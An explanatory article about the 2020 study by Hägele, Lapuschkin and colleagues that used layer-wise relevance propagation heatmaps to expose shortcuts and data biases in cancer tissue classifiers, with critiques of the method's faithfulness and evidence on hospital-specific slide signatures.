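# Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues on explanation heatmaps for cancer tissue classifiers

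## The 2020 study and the problem it addressed

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease by examining tissue under a microscope, and pathologists confirm most cancers this way. Researchers have trained neural networks to do part of this work. Given an image of stained tissue, the network returns a score for how strongly the image indicates a tumour. These networks often do well on test images, but a good test result does not show which features of the image a network used, and a network can be right for reasons that have nothing to do with cancer.

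In April 2020, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues published a study of this problem in the journal *Scientific Reports*, under the title *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*. They trained networks to recognise three kinds of tumour, then applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output score back through its layers to the input pixels. The resulting heatmap shows which pixels counted for or against "cancer".

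### From slide to patch

Tissue is almost colourless under a microscope, so laboratories stain thin slices of it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. The pathologist looks at the size and outline of the nuclei, how densely the cells crowd together, and whether they are arranged as in healthy tissue of that organ. Hägele and colleagues point out that adjacent tissue and the relative positions of cells can also decide whether a region counts as tumour. The pathologist also has to recognise and disregard other features of the slide, such as blood vessels, immune cells, dead tissue, and folds or tears from the preparation.

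A scanned slide can contain more than a billion pixels, far more than a standard image network accepts at once, so researchers cut it into small square patches that the network classifies one at a time. A smaller patch locates a tumour more exactly, but a larger one shows more context, and researchers usually choose a size that covers several cells. The patches in this study measure 200 × 200 pixels.

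A pathologist outlines regions on the slide and records what each contains. Every patch cut from a region is labelled "tumour" or "no tumour" accordingly. During training, the network scores a patch, and an algorithm compares the score with the label and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of steps, the scores match most of the labels. The labels don't identify nuclei or indicate that they matter, so the network can use any pattern of pixels that helps predict the label, whether or not a pathologist would accept it as evidence. After training, the developers can run the network across a whole slide, patch by patch, and map where it detects tumour.

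### Why a test score can miss a shortcut

Developers normally test a classifier on images kept out of training. This exposes a network that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a shortcut (a cue unrelated to the task) if the test images contain the same cue.

A score on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data estimates how often the model will be right on further data from that source. Suppose an incidental feature always accompanies the label. A model that relies on the feature can then give the same answers as one that relies on the tumour, and so earn the same score. Only images in which the feature appears without the label, or the label without the feature, would distinguish the two models, and developers who do not know about the feature have no particular reason to collect such images.

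Machine-learning researchers call a model that gets right answers in this way a Clever Hans predictor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to Hans, a horse that seemed to have learned to understand human language. Closer examination showed that Hans was responding to his questioners' slight facial expressions and stopped answering when he could not see a face.

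The best-known machine case also concerns horses. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 object classes that computer-vision researchers used as a benchmark for years. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used it to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that condenses the local textures of an image into one long list of numbers and separates the classes with a linear rule. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the neural network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. (Average precision is high when a model ranks pictures that contain horses above those that do not.) In the heatmaps, the neural network's relevance lay on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay almost entirely on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner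 of the picture.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the case in more detail. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets carried such a tag, which the benchmark's users had overlooked for almost a decade. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse there. The neural network's output barely changed when they removed the tag.

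Those edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap alone, because changing the suspected cue also changed the classifier's answer. The tag cannot account for the whole 80%, however, since most horse pictures had none. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the classifier's heatmaps by similarity and found that it had other strategies too. It labeled some pictures "horse" because of a horse and rider, and others because of wooden hurdles and the usual surroundings of a riding competition. Short retellings tend to refer only to an image classifier, but the neural network passed on the horse pictures and a different model failed.

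Bach and colleagues had already concluded in 2015 that researchers should use heatmaps while they collect data and choose between models. The 2020 study applies that advice to medicine, where a wrong answer does more harm and fewer people can tell from a picture that something is wrong.

### Lapuschkin and his co-authors

Sebastian Lapuschkin, whose early papers appeared under the name Sebastian Bach, links the two lines of work. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to let a human expert check what a classifier's decision was based on. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin research institute where Lapuschkin works, includes that paper in his list of publications. The list also gives the horse-tag paper under Lapuschkin, although the preprint bears the name Bach. He is thus first author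 of the paper that introduced LRP, of the first report on the horse tag and of the 2019 "Clever Hans" paper. The institute's own history, *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, credits LRP to a team led by Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek.

In August 2025, Fraunhofer HHI (2025) described Lapuschkin as leader of its Explainable Artificial Intelligence group. Its staff page still listed him as head of the group in March 2026, a title Samek also held.

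Lapuschkin is the third of the tissue study's eight authors, after Miriam Hägele and Philipp Seegerer, both of the machine-learning group at TU Berlin. Five of the six people who wrote the original LRP paper also co-wrote this one: Lapuschkin, Müller, Samek, Alexander Binder and the pathologist Frederick Klauschen. The study is therefore a demonstration by the method's developers rather than an independent test. Hägele and colleagues do say that their results should hold for other heatmap methods with equally fine resolution.

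### The data and the three networks

Hägele and colleagues took their slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American archive of tumour samples. They used its collections for skin melanoma, invasive breast cancer and lung adenocarcinoma. A board-certified pathologist chose and marked regions of normal tissue, diseased tissue and artefacts on the slides, and the team cut its patches from those regions.

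| Collection | Patient cases | Patches | Tumour patches | Weighted F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 38 | 26,746 | 19,139 (71.6%) | 0.87 |
| Breast | 72 | 2,748 | 2,308 (84.0%) | 0.95 |
| Lung | 39 | 13,165 | 4,805 (36.5%) | 0.90 |

The team trained a separate network for each of the three collections. Each started from a version of GoogLeNet, a standard image-recognition network published in 2015, that was already trained on everyday photographs. The team then fine-tuned it, continuing the training on tissue patches to adapt it to the new task. This approach needs less tissue data because the early layers already respond to edges and textures.

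Pretraining on ImageNet may offer less protection in pathology than it does with photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the neural network ignored the copyright tag partly because it had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs whose classes include zebras and a type of horse. ImageNet has no classes for diseased tissue, so pretraining on it does not teach a network to recognize disease in pathology images.

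Hägele and colleagues split the cases by patient, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Splitting by patient matters because patches from one patient resemble one another, so a network tested on patients from its training set could do well by recognising their tissue. During training, the team randomly shifted and rotated the patches, and drew extra patches from the rarer class so that each batch of 128 held equal numbers of both classes. They chose the number of training passes by threefold cross-validation, in which they trained on two thirds of the training data, measured the error on the remaining third, and rotated the thirds. They then trained on the full training set for the number of passes that had given the lowest average error.

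The scores in the table combine two quantities. Precision is the share of the patches called tumour that really are tumour. Recall is the share of the real tumour patches that the network finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would. Take a test set with 100 tumour patches. If a network calls 90 patches tumour and 80 of them are, its precision is 0.89, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 score is 0.84. Hägele and colleagues calculated one F1 score for "tumour" and another for "no tumour", then averaged the two in proportion to the number of patches truly in each class.

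That weighting makes the three results hard to compare directly. In the breast collection, 84% of the patches are tumour, so a model that labelled every patch as tumour would score about 0.77, assuming the test patches have the same mix as the whole collection. The same approach would score about 0.60 on melanoma. Most lung patches are free of tumour, so a model that never reported tumour there would score about 0.49. Relative to these baselines, the lung network's 0.90 is at least as good as the breast network's 0.95. All three networks had clearly learned something that predicts the labels. The test groups were small, though, since a fifth of the patients is about eight people each for melanoma and lung, and about fourteen for breast.

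### Four difficulties with tissue data

Hägele and colleagues name four difficulties in training any classifier on tissue slides. The first is noise in the labels. Pathologists disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier readings, so the labels a network learns from are partly a matter of judgement. The F1 scores above measure agreement with a pathologist's annotations, which can differ slightly from the disease actually present.

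Staining also varies, so the same tissue can come out in different shades from one dataset to the next, and the Cancer Genome Atlas slides come from many sites. Classes can be imbalanced, as in the breast collection, which has more than five tumour patches for every one without tumour. Finally, labelled data are scarce because each label takes an expert's time. The breast collection has the most patients of the three but only about 38 patches per patient, compared with about 700 for melanoma.

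The authors believe that these conditions make it easy for a bias to enter the data unnoticed, and that the division of labour adds to the risk. Pathologists supply the labels, while the model builders typically have only basic medical knowledge. A pathologist ignores an irrelevant mark on a slide without thinking, and may never mention it to a colleague whose algorithm cannot filter it out. The conventional safeguard is a second test set, from another source, without the bias. This would need another large round of expert annotation, which is the scarcest resource.

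Hägele and colleagues mainly argue that pixel-level heatmaps can expose such biases when test scores cannot, often from one affected image and without new labels. They therefore recommend that developers use heatmaps alongside the usual scores, both while building a classifier and after it goes into use.

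## How relevance heatmaps are computed and tested

LRP computes a heatmap by dividing the score for "cancer" among the neurons of the layer below the output, then dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on down to the pixels. The share a neuron or pixel receives is its relevance, which is positive for evidence of cancer and negative for evidence against it.

### The two rules

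The division depends on what happened when the network scored the image. If neuron i feeds neuron j, its contribution zᵢⱼ is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. Hägele and colleagues used two rules to turn contributions into relevance. In the final layer, which combines the network's last features into a score, they used the ε-rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

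Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to it. The constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero, and the team set it to 1. In the convolutional layers they used the αβ-rule, which handles positive contributions (z⁺) and negative ones (z⁻) separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻] · Rⱼ

They set α to 1 and β to 0, so the second term is zero. Each neuron's relevance then goes only to the inputs that raised its activation, in proportion to how much they raised it.

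Suppose a neuron with relevance 6 receives contributions of +4, +2 and −3, which sum to 3. Under the ε-rule with ε = 1, the denominator is 3 + 1 = 4, so the first input receives 4/4 × 6 = 6. Under the αβ-rule, the denominator is the sum of the positive contributions, 4 + 2 = 6, so the same input receives 4/6 × 6 = 4.

| Contribution | Relevance under the ε-rule | Relevance under the αβ-rule |
|---|---|---|
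| +4 | 6 | 4 |
| +2 | 3 | 2 |
| −3 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Total: 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

The ε-rule loses some relevance (1.5 in this example) but keeps both the positive and negative contributions. The αβ-rule preserves the total relevance and drops the negative contribution.

If the neuron's relevance were −6, the αβ-rule would pass on −4, −2 and 0. The rule multiplies relevance by fractions between 0 and 1, so it cannot change a sign. A blue pixel's negative sign must therefore come from the final layer, where a feature that lowers the cancer score receives negative relevance. If a pattern in healthy tissue suppresses a neuron in the middle of the network that responds to tumour nuclei, that pattern is evidence against cancer, but it receives no relevance from that neuron. The heatmaps can therefore show less evidence against cancer than the network used.

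The team assembled the heatmap of a larger region, or tile, from many patches. For their measurements, they divided all values by the highest value in any heatmap. This preserves the differences between patches, whereas scaling each patch separately would have made one with hardly any evidence of cancer look as red as one with strong evidence. They scaled the pictures in the paper locally, so the colours there are a less reliable guide to how strong the evidence is.

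### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it agrees with what a human expert would point to. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, warn against confusing the two in medical imaging. A heatmap may highlight a lesion even though altering the lesion barely changes the prediction. A faithful heatmap may also look wrong to a clinician because the model relies on something other than the disease. The heatmaps that highlighted a copyright tag instead of a horse were implausible, but they correctly showed what the classifier was using.

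Hägele and colleagues measured plausibility. A pathologist on the team marked individual cells on five held-out tiles for each cancer:

| Cancer | Cells marked | Of which cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 1,803 | 820 |
| Melanoma | 3,961 | 2,247 |
| Lung | 2,722 | 1,650 |

The pathologist left out cells that were too ambiguous to identify, and outlined blood vessels, dead tissue and artefacts as areas. The team scored each cell by the mean positive relevance in a circle roughly the size of an average cancer cell, placed around the cell's centre. They calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer cell has a higher score than a randomly chosen structure of another kind. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Blank heatmaps score 0.5, and so did random ones over 100 runs.

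All three networks had AUCs clearly above 0.5. Up close, the strongest relevance lay on the nuclei and the surrounding cytoplasm, where a pathologist would also look. The melanoma network scored lower than the breast and lung networks, which the team traced to two of its five tiles. These contained tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes (TILs), immune cells that have moved into a tumour, which had received small amounts of positive relevance. Without the two tiles, the melanoma AUC was 0.94.

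That figure is based on three tiles, and the team dropped the other two after seeing the results. Still, the cell-level test revealed the network's response to lymphocytes, which the patch-level F1 score did not show. One possible explanation is that the labels cover everything in a tumour region, including immune cells, so a network may learn to treat lymphocytes as weak evidence of cancer.

The heatmap could also be wrong. LRP might assign relevance to lymphocytes that had little effect on the score, and the AUC would fall in the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers could have painted out the lymphocytes and checked whether the cancer score dropped, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag.

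The test also assumes that an ideal model uses every cancer cell. A network that only has to detect whether a patch contains tumour might need just a few unmistakable cells, and the test would count the other cancer cells as misses. The test also ignores relevance on the tissue between cells. Hägele and colleagues chose this because a heatmap can't clearly show whether the arrangement of cells mattered or the cells themselves. But a network that relied heavily on connective tissue, or on a stain in an empty corner, could still get a high AUC if cancer cells received more relevance than other cells.

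The patch scores may also account for much of a high AUC. The relevance values in a patch add up to roughly the network's evidence for cancer there, and the team preserved the differences in these totals between patches. Cells in patches that the network classifies as cancer therefore tend to score higher than cells elsewhere. A heatmap that marked every nucleus in a patch equally would still do well on a tile where tumour and healthy tissue are separate, and it would do worst where other cells, such as lymphocytes, are mixed in with the tumour.

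### Changing the class mix in training

Hägele and colleagues also checked whether heatmaps reflect a known change in training. They trained one melanoma network on batches with equal numbers of cancer and non-cancer patches, and another on batches with 80% cancer patches.

| Cancer patches per batch | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

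Out of 100 cancer patches, the balanced network misses 12, while the network trained mostly on cancer misses 8 but raises slightly more false alarms. Their F1 scores are almost the same, but the balanced network's heatmaps were a mixture of red and blue, while the other network's were almost entirely red. Hägele and colleagues suggest that developers could choose the mix of training patches to suit the task. For example, a tool that searches lymph nodes for tiny metastases should flag even unlikely candidates.

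According to one sentence in the published paper, the balanced network has the higher recall, but this contradicts the paper's table and the caption of the heatmap figure. The sentence is almost certainly a slip, because it also compares the "class-balanced" network with the "uniform sampling" one, and these are the same network.

### Resolution

Other kinds of heatmap were already in use in pathology. A probability map colours each patch by the network's output, so a patch of 40,000 pixels gets a single value. Grad-CAM weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their influence on the class score, so it locates evidence within a patch only on that layer's coarse grid. LRP assigns a value to every pixel, and the researchers can average these values over a cell or any other structure. Hägele and colleagues argue that a coarse map can miss a structure smaller than one square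 of its grid.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also plotted cell-level curves for Grad-CAM, but not for the probability map. A curve for the probability map would have shown how much of the AUC comes from patch scores alone. Fine resolution also doesn't guarantee that a heatmap is faithful, since a method can place relevance precisely on pixels that the network did not use.

### Do the later layers affect the heatmap?

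The most serious objection to these heatmaps concerns the αβ-rule. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that with α = 1 and β = 0, the later layers of a network gradually lose their influence on the heatmap. Those layers determine the prediction, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on them cannot explain it.

A toy network with two neurons per layer shows the mechanism. Each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other neuron in that layer. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 60:40 after one layer, 52:48 after two and 50.4:49.6 after three. If it starts on the right, the split after three layers is 49.6:50.4, so the starting point makes almost no difference by then.

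In general, the rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues consider a sequence of such matrices that approaches a limit. They prove that the product converges to a matrix of rank 1, unless the limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles to each other. A rank-1 matrix has the form C = cγᵀ. For any vector v of relevance from the later layers,

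Cv = c(γᵀv),

and γᵀv is a single number. The pattern c stays the same whatever v is, and the later layers can change only its strength and its sign. When the researchers applied the rule throughout VGG-16, a standard image network, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical.

Hägele and colleagues used the ε-rule, which keeps negative values, in the final layer. Sixt and colleagues tested a similar combination of rules, with ε = 0 in the dense layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomising the network's weights changed the heatmaps, but mainly in the intensity of broad areas, while the fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, a deeper network, the combination did not prevent the convergence even across the image as a whole. One reason is that ResNet-50 averages each feature over the whole image before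 its single dense layer, so the backward pass sends the same signal to every location.

The tissue networks also pool over the whole image before one dense layer, which makes ResNet-50 the closer comparison. But Sixt and colleagues did not test GoogLeNet, which contains many 1 × 1 convolutions, and in these convergence happens only separately at each location. The class-mix experiment doesn't show whether the heatmap pattern is fixed, because its two heatmaps differed mainly in the sign and strength of relevance, which the final layer can change even if the pattern is fixed.

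Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may matter less for tasks where local, low-level features are enough, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Recognising tumour from the texture of nuclei may partly be such a task. But a heatmap that marks nuclei because the early layers respond to them would look just as plausible if the later layers ignored the nuclei.

### The reply from LRP's developers

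In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, including Lapuschkin, Samek and Müller, responded to a related criticism. They criticised a check that Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, in which researchers replace a network's weights with random ones, from the last layer downwards, and see whether the heatmap changes. LRP heatmaps often change little in this check.

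The reply makes two arguments against ranking methods by this check. First, the usual measure of similarity between heatmaps depends on how closely their values vary together, so pure noise gets an excellent score, which favours gradient methods because their heatmaps are noisy. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and the features with large activations there will probably still dominate the output, so a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure.

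Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 regions that each method ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. LRP did substantially better than three gradient-based methods. They concede that randomisation can still show whether a heatmap responds to the weights at all, and that occlusion is imperfect because it produces unnatural images.

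This is a good answer to anyone who ranks heatmap methods by how much they change under randomisation. But it doesn't address the proof, which concerns the arithmetic of the rule and needs no randomised network. The paper cites Sixt and colleagues but never discusses the proof. In their main measurement, Sixt and colleagues kept the weights unchanged, fed random relevance into the upper layers and found that the results became aligned as they passed down through the network. Neither noisy heatmaps nor surviving activations can explain that. The occlusion result doesn't settle the question either, because Guided Backpropagation, which is also insensitive to the later layers, did well in that test too.

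Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that the α = 1, β = 0 rule partly reconstructs the input from the weights of the neurons that the input activated. This can also happen with random weights, which would explain why randomising a model's weights changes its heatmaps so little. The highlighted pixels are those that activate many neurons, so covering them disrupts the prediction. On this account, a heatmap shows which information from the image reached the decision, rather than how much each pixel mattered.

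Zheng and colleagues tested both earlier explanations on VGG-16. When they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, the heatmaps lost much of their content, so the later layers do have some influence. This narrows where the proof applies in practice but doesn't refute it, because the proof describes a limit and deleting weights may break its conditions. They also computed heatmaps from only the largest or only the smallest activations. When they started from the higher layers, the two heatmaps were the same, which counts against the idea that large activations keep the heatmap stable.

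Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) offer another reason for the stability in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*: the limits on LRP's values under this rule do not depend on the size of the weights. But these limits give little information about where in the image the values fall. Binder and colleagues write that the mechanisms behind LRP's high faithfulness "remain insufficiently understood".

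### Evidence from tissue slides

The occlusion results in LRP's favour come from everyday photographs and from comparisons with gradient methods. Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, ran a similar test on H&E slides of prostate tissue from 10 patients. They compared a version of LRP that includes the αβ-rule with three relatives of Grad-CAM and with occlusion used to produce heatmaps. They removed 10% to 50% of the pixels that each method ranked highest. All three Grad-CAM relatives were clearly more faithful than LRP, and occlusion was also more faithful. LRP took about 3 minutes per slide and occlusion about 27, while the Grad-CAM relatives were faster than both.

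This is the closest evidence to the 2020 study, and it weakens the case for choosing LRP for its resolution. But it comes from one VGG-16 network and one way of removing pixels, and the removal method can greatly affect the results. Poolpol and colleagues compared heatmap methods, not including LRP, on breast MRI scans. They removed the highest-ranked regions and measured the model's remaining confidence, where lower is better. When they painted the regions black, a random ranking scored 0.355, within the real methods' range of 0.346 to 0.358. When they hid the same regions inside the network instead, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the best methods 0.336. The top two methods also changed places depending on how the researchers filled the removed regions.

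*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that LRP users report their rules and parameters, compare the heatmaps with other methods and with perturbation tests, and measure how far the heatmaps overlap with regions that experts have marked. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that a method largely insensitive to a model's parameters should not by itself support strong claims about the model's reasoning. Hägele and colleagues reported their rules, measured the overlap with a pathologist's marks and compared LRP with Grad-CAM, but did not run an occlusion or randomisation test on the three tumour networks.

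## Three kinds of bias in tissue data

Hägele and colleagues' bias experiments partly make up for the missing occlusion test. In each one, the team knew beforehand what the network was likely to get wrong and could check whether the heatmaps showed it.

| Bias | Definition | Experiment | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset bias | A regularity in every class and in the test data, which the model learns as if it were part of the task | Each label describes only the central cell of the patch | Known beforehand, then amplified |
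| Class-correlated bias | A feature that accompanies one label without defining it | Every cancer patch has a small coloured square | Planted |
| Sampling bias | The absence from the training data of a tissue type that the model will meet in use | The training data contain no dead tissue | Planted |

The team discovered none of these biases through a heatmap. The one unexpected behaviour in the study was the melanoma network's response to lymphocytes.

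### Labels that describe one cell

To study dataset bias, the team used a separate collection of 2,116 breast tissue patches, each 200 × 200 pixels. The label of a patch depends only on the cell at its centre, so a patch with a healthy cell in the middle counts as healthy even if cancer cells surround it. The test patches follow the same rule, so a network that uses only the centre does well on them. The rule becomes a bias when developers run the network across a whole slide, where cancer cells can lie anywhere in a patch.

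To make the effect stronger, the team trained one network without the random shifts it normally used. It trained another on random crops of 120 × 120 pixels. The first network's relevance was concentrated at the centre, both in single heatmaps and in an average over 896 patches. This network sometimes missed cancer in new tiles, mostly where the cancer cells were off-centre. The second network's relevance was spread much more evenly.

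Hägele and colleagues also report that the AUC rose by 5% on seven held-out tiles, which their abstract calls a "trend". This is almost certainly the cell-level AUC computed from heatmaps, the only AUC their methods describe. A network that concentrates relevance in the middle of each patch gives little to a cancer cell near the edge, so it can get a low AUC even when it classifies the patch correctly. The gain may therefore largely reflect the spread of relevance they had already found. An ordinary test score on patches with off-centre cancer would have shown whether detection improved too.

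Training on crops corrected the bias that the heatmap had revealed. The team's usual training already included random shifts, so a developer who followed that routine would have avoided much of this bias without a heatmap. The two networks also received different amounts of tissue per input, since a crop covers only 36% of the area of a full patch.

### Labelling bias and label noise

Hägele and colleagues' result for the central-cell rule, a systematic labelling bias, doesn't apply to label noise, where the errors are unsystematic. They ran no experiment on label noise.

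A network can learn a systematic labeling rule. When the label depends on position, position helps to predict it, and the heatmaps show relevance concentrated in the positions that determine the label. Random labeling errors make training less efficient and limit how well any model can agree with the labels, but no part of the image predicts them, so they don't appear in any particular place on a heatmap.

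Labelling by pathologists can introduce either random noise or a consistent bias. If two pathologists share the work and differ at random over borderline tissue, their labels will be noisy. But when one pathologist marks all the slides and always counts a certain borderline pattern as tumour, the network can learn that habit, and testing won't reveal it because the test labels follow the same habit.

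Cropping also removed the positional cue without correcting the labels, which turned one problem into something like the other. A 120-pixel crop from a 200-pixel patch always contains the patch's centre, but at a varying position. A crop with a healthy central cell and cancer cells around it is still labelled healthy, but nothing in the crop now shows which cell the label describes.

### A coloured square in every cancer patch

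The team planted a class-correlated bias by replacing a 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner of every cancer patch with a single colour close to those of H&E stain. The square covers 25 of a patch's 40,000 pixels and is hardly visible in some patches. A network trained on these patches reached 100% accuracy on test patches that had the same square. Both its individual heatmaps and the average heatmap for the class highlighted the corner instead of the cells.

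This is the study's clearest evidence that LRP can find a shortcut. A perfect score is hard to explain without the square, and the heatmap of a single affected patch was enough to locate it. But the result doesn't refute Sixt and colleagues' objection that the later layers barely influence the heatmap. Training on the square could have changed the early layers too, and the heatmap might reflect only those.

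It is also an easy case, because the square appeared in every cancer patch and in no other. The 100% score would have made a careful developer suspicious, since none of the study's ordinary networks scored perfectly. A real artefact would usually appear with the label only some of the time, and the network would combine it with genuine signs of cancer.

Hägele and colleagues name tissue folds and tears as natural sources of bias, because in a small dataset these can fall mostly in one class by chance. Tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes (TILs) are another. If most tumour patches contain them and few normal patches do, a network may learn to detect the lymphocytes instead of cancer cells.

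Some of these examples are easier to spot than others. Anyone can see that an empty corner or a fold is the wrong place for evidence of cancer. But lymphocytes are real cells inside the tumour, so only someone who can tell the cell types apart would question relevance on them. Even then, the heatmap doesn't show whether the network would still recognise the tumour without the lymphocytes.

### Dead tissue missing from the training data

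Sampling bias often arises when annotators skip tissue they know is irrelevant to the question, so the network never learns what that tissue looks like. To reproduce this, the team removed all necrotic (dead) tissue from the melanoma training data, then compared the resulting network with one trained on the full set.

On an example tile, the network trained without necrosis mistook large parts of the dead tissue for cancer, while the other network did not. The team then measured the mean relevance of every necrotic region on five tiles with one to five such regions each. The network trained without necrosis gave positive relevance to half of the regions, and its values varied widely between regions. The other network's values were fairly constant.

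An explanation is most useful when the network gives the right answer for the wrong reason, as it did with the square and the central-cell rule. Here the network mistakes dead tissue for cancer, so a probability map would also show the error, though too coarsely to separate a small area of necrosis from the tumour beside it. Hägele and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of map on necrosis. They point out that one example can reveal the problem, whereas a test score would need many labelled examples, and this applies to both kinds of map.

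They also note that this method reveals tissue missing from the training data only where the particular model misclassifies it. A developer who checked only the half of the necrotic regions that the model classified correctly would have seen no sign that the training data lacked necrosis. The team suggests running an early model on unlabelled slides, asking experts to annotate only the failures, and adding these to the next training set. This reduces the annotation work, but someone still has to look through the heatmaps and recognise the failures.

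### The hospital as a hard case

In all three experiments, the error was tied to a specific part of the image, either the centre, a corner or a region of dead tissue. Hospitals also leave traces on their slides, because laboratories differ in how they preserve, cut, stain and scan tissue, but these traces affect the whole image.

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) measured this signature in the Cancer Genome Atlas, the archive that supplied the 2020 study's tumour slides. For each of six cancers, they trained a network to identify which hospital or other site had submitted a slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. A network that received only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences between patient groups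 explain little of the slide networks' accuracy. After stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of slides towards a common standard, the AUC was still above 0.850 for every cancer.

Howard and colleagues then asked whether networks trained for other purposes use the signature. In ordinary cross-validation, slides from one hospital can appear in both the training and test data. They compared this with a split that puts all of a hospital's slides in one or the other. Across 58 features of patients and tumours, the AUC was an average of 0.069 lower under the second split. Of the 56 features that networks could predict under the ordinary split, 20 were no longer detectable. The AUC for predicting ancestry from breast cancer slides fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is about chance. Results changed little for features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as whether a breast cancer is ductal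 or lobular.

The 2020 study split its data by patient, so the same hospital could supply both training and test slides. That alone doesn't mean its networks used the signature. If a hospital contributed both tumour and normal patches, a network is unlikely to learn to associate that hospital's staining with either class.

Site accuracy can also be misleading when a dataset mixes cancers. In *Biased data, biased AI*, features from a network trained on everyday objects identified the source of Cancer Genome Atlas slides with 70% accuracy. Features from a network of the same design, trained on the archive's cancer types, reached more than 86%. Cancer training may have strengthened the site signature, but a simpler possibility is that recognising the cancer narrows down the site. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points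 out that each site code in the archive stands for one combination of institution and cancer type. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing each cancer separately.

The hospital signature can fall under any of the three categories. If all the slides come from one hospital, its signature is a dataset bias. If most of the cancer slides come from one hospital and most of the normal slides from another, it is a class-correlated bias. If the model is later given slides from a hospital that was missing from its training data, the problem resembles sampling bias, although the training data lacks an appearance rather than a tissue type. The categories therefore describe how a feature is distributed across the data, which suggests a remedy, such as including more hospitals, balancing them across the labels, or keeping them apart in testing.

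Heatmaps are much less help in detecting this bias. A network that recognises a hospital by the tint of the nuclei in its slides would probably put relevance on the nuclei, and so would a network that examines their shape. Both heatmaps would look plausible to a pathologist, and both could score well in the cell-level test. Howard and colleagues found the signature by using records of where each slide came from, which archives often keep.

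### Do pretrained models still encode the hospital?

Since 2020, many researchers have started from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many slides without diagnostic labels, instead of training a separate network for each cancer. The model turns each patch into a long list of numbers, called features, and a small classifier learns the task from them. Because the pretraining slides can come from many hospitals, developers might hope that the features do not depend on where a slide was made.

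In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten pathology foundation models on 2,000 patches from the Cancer Genome Atlas, covering five cancers and five medical centres. Simple classifiers identified the centre from the models' features with 93% to 99% accuracy. For the model Phikon-v2, they identified the centre in 99.3% of cases and the cancer type in 83.0%.

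They also measured which kind of information dominates. For every patch, they took the 50 patches with the most similar features and calculated a robustness index:

R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

If 30 neighbours on average share the patch's cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 confused breast and colon cancer, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the patch's own centre, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

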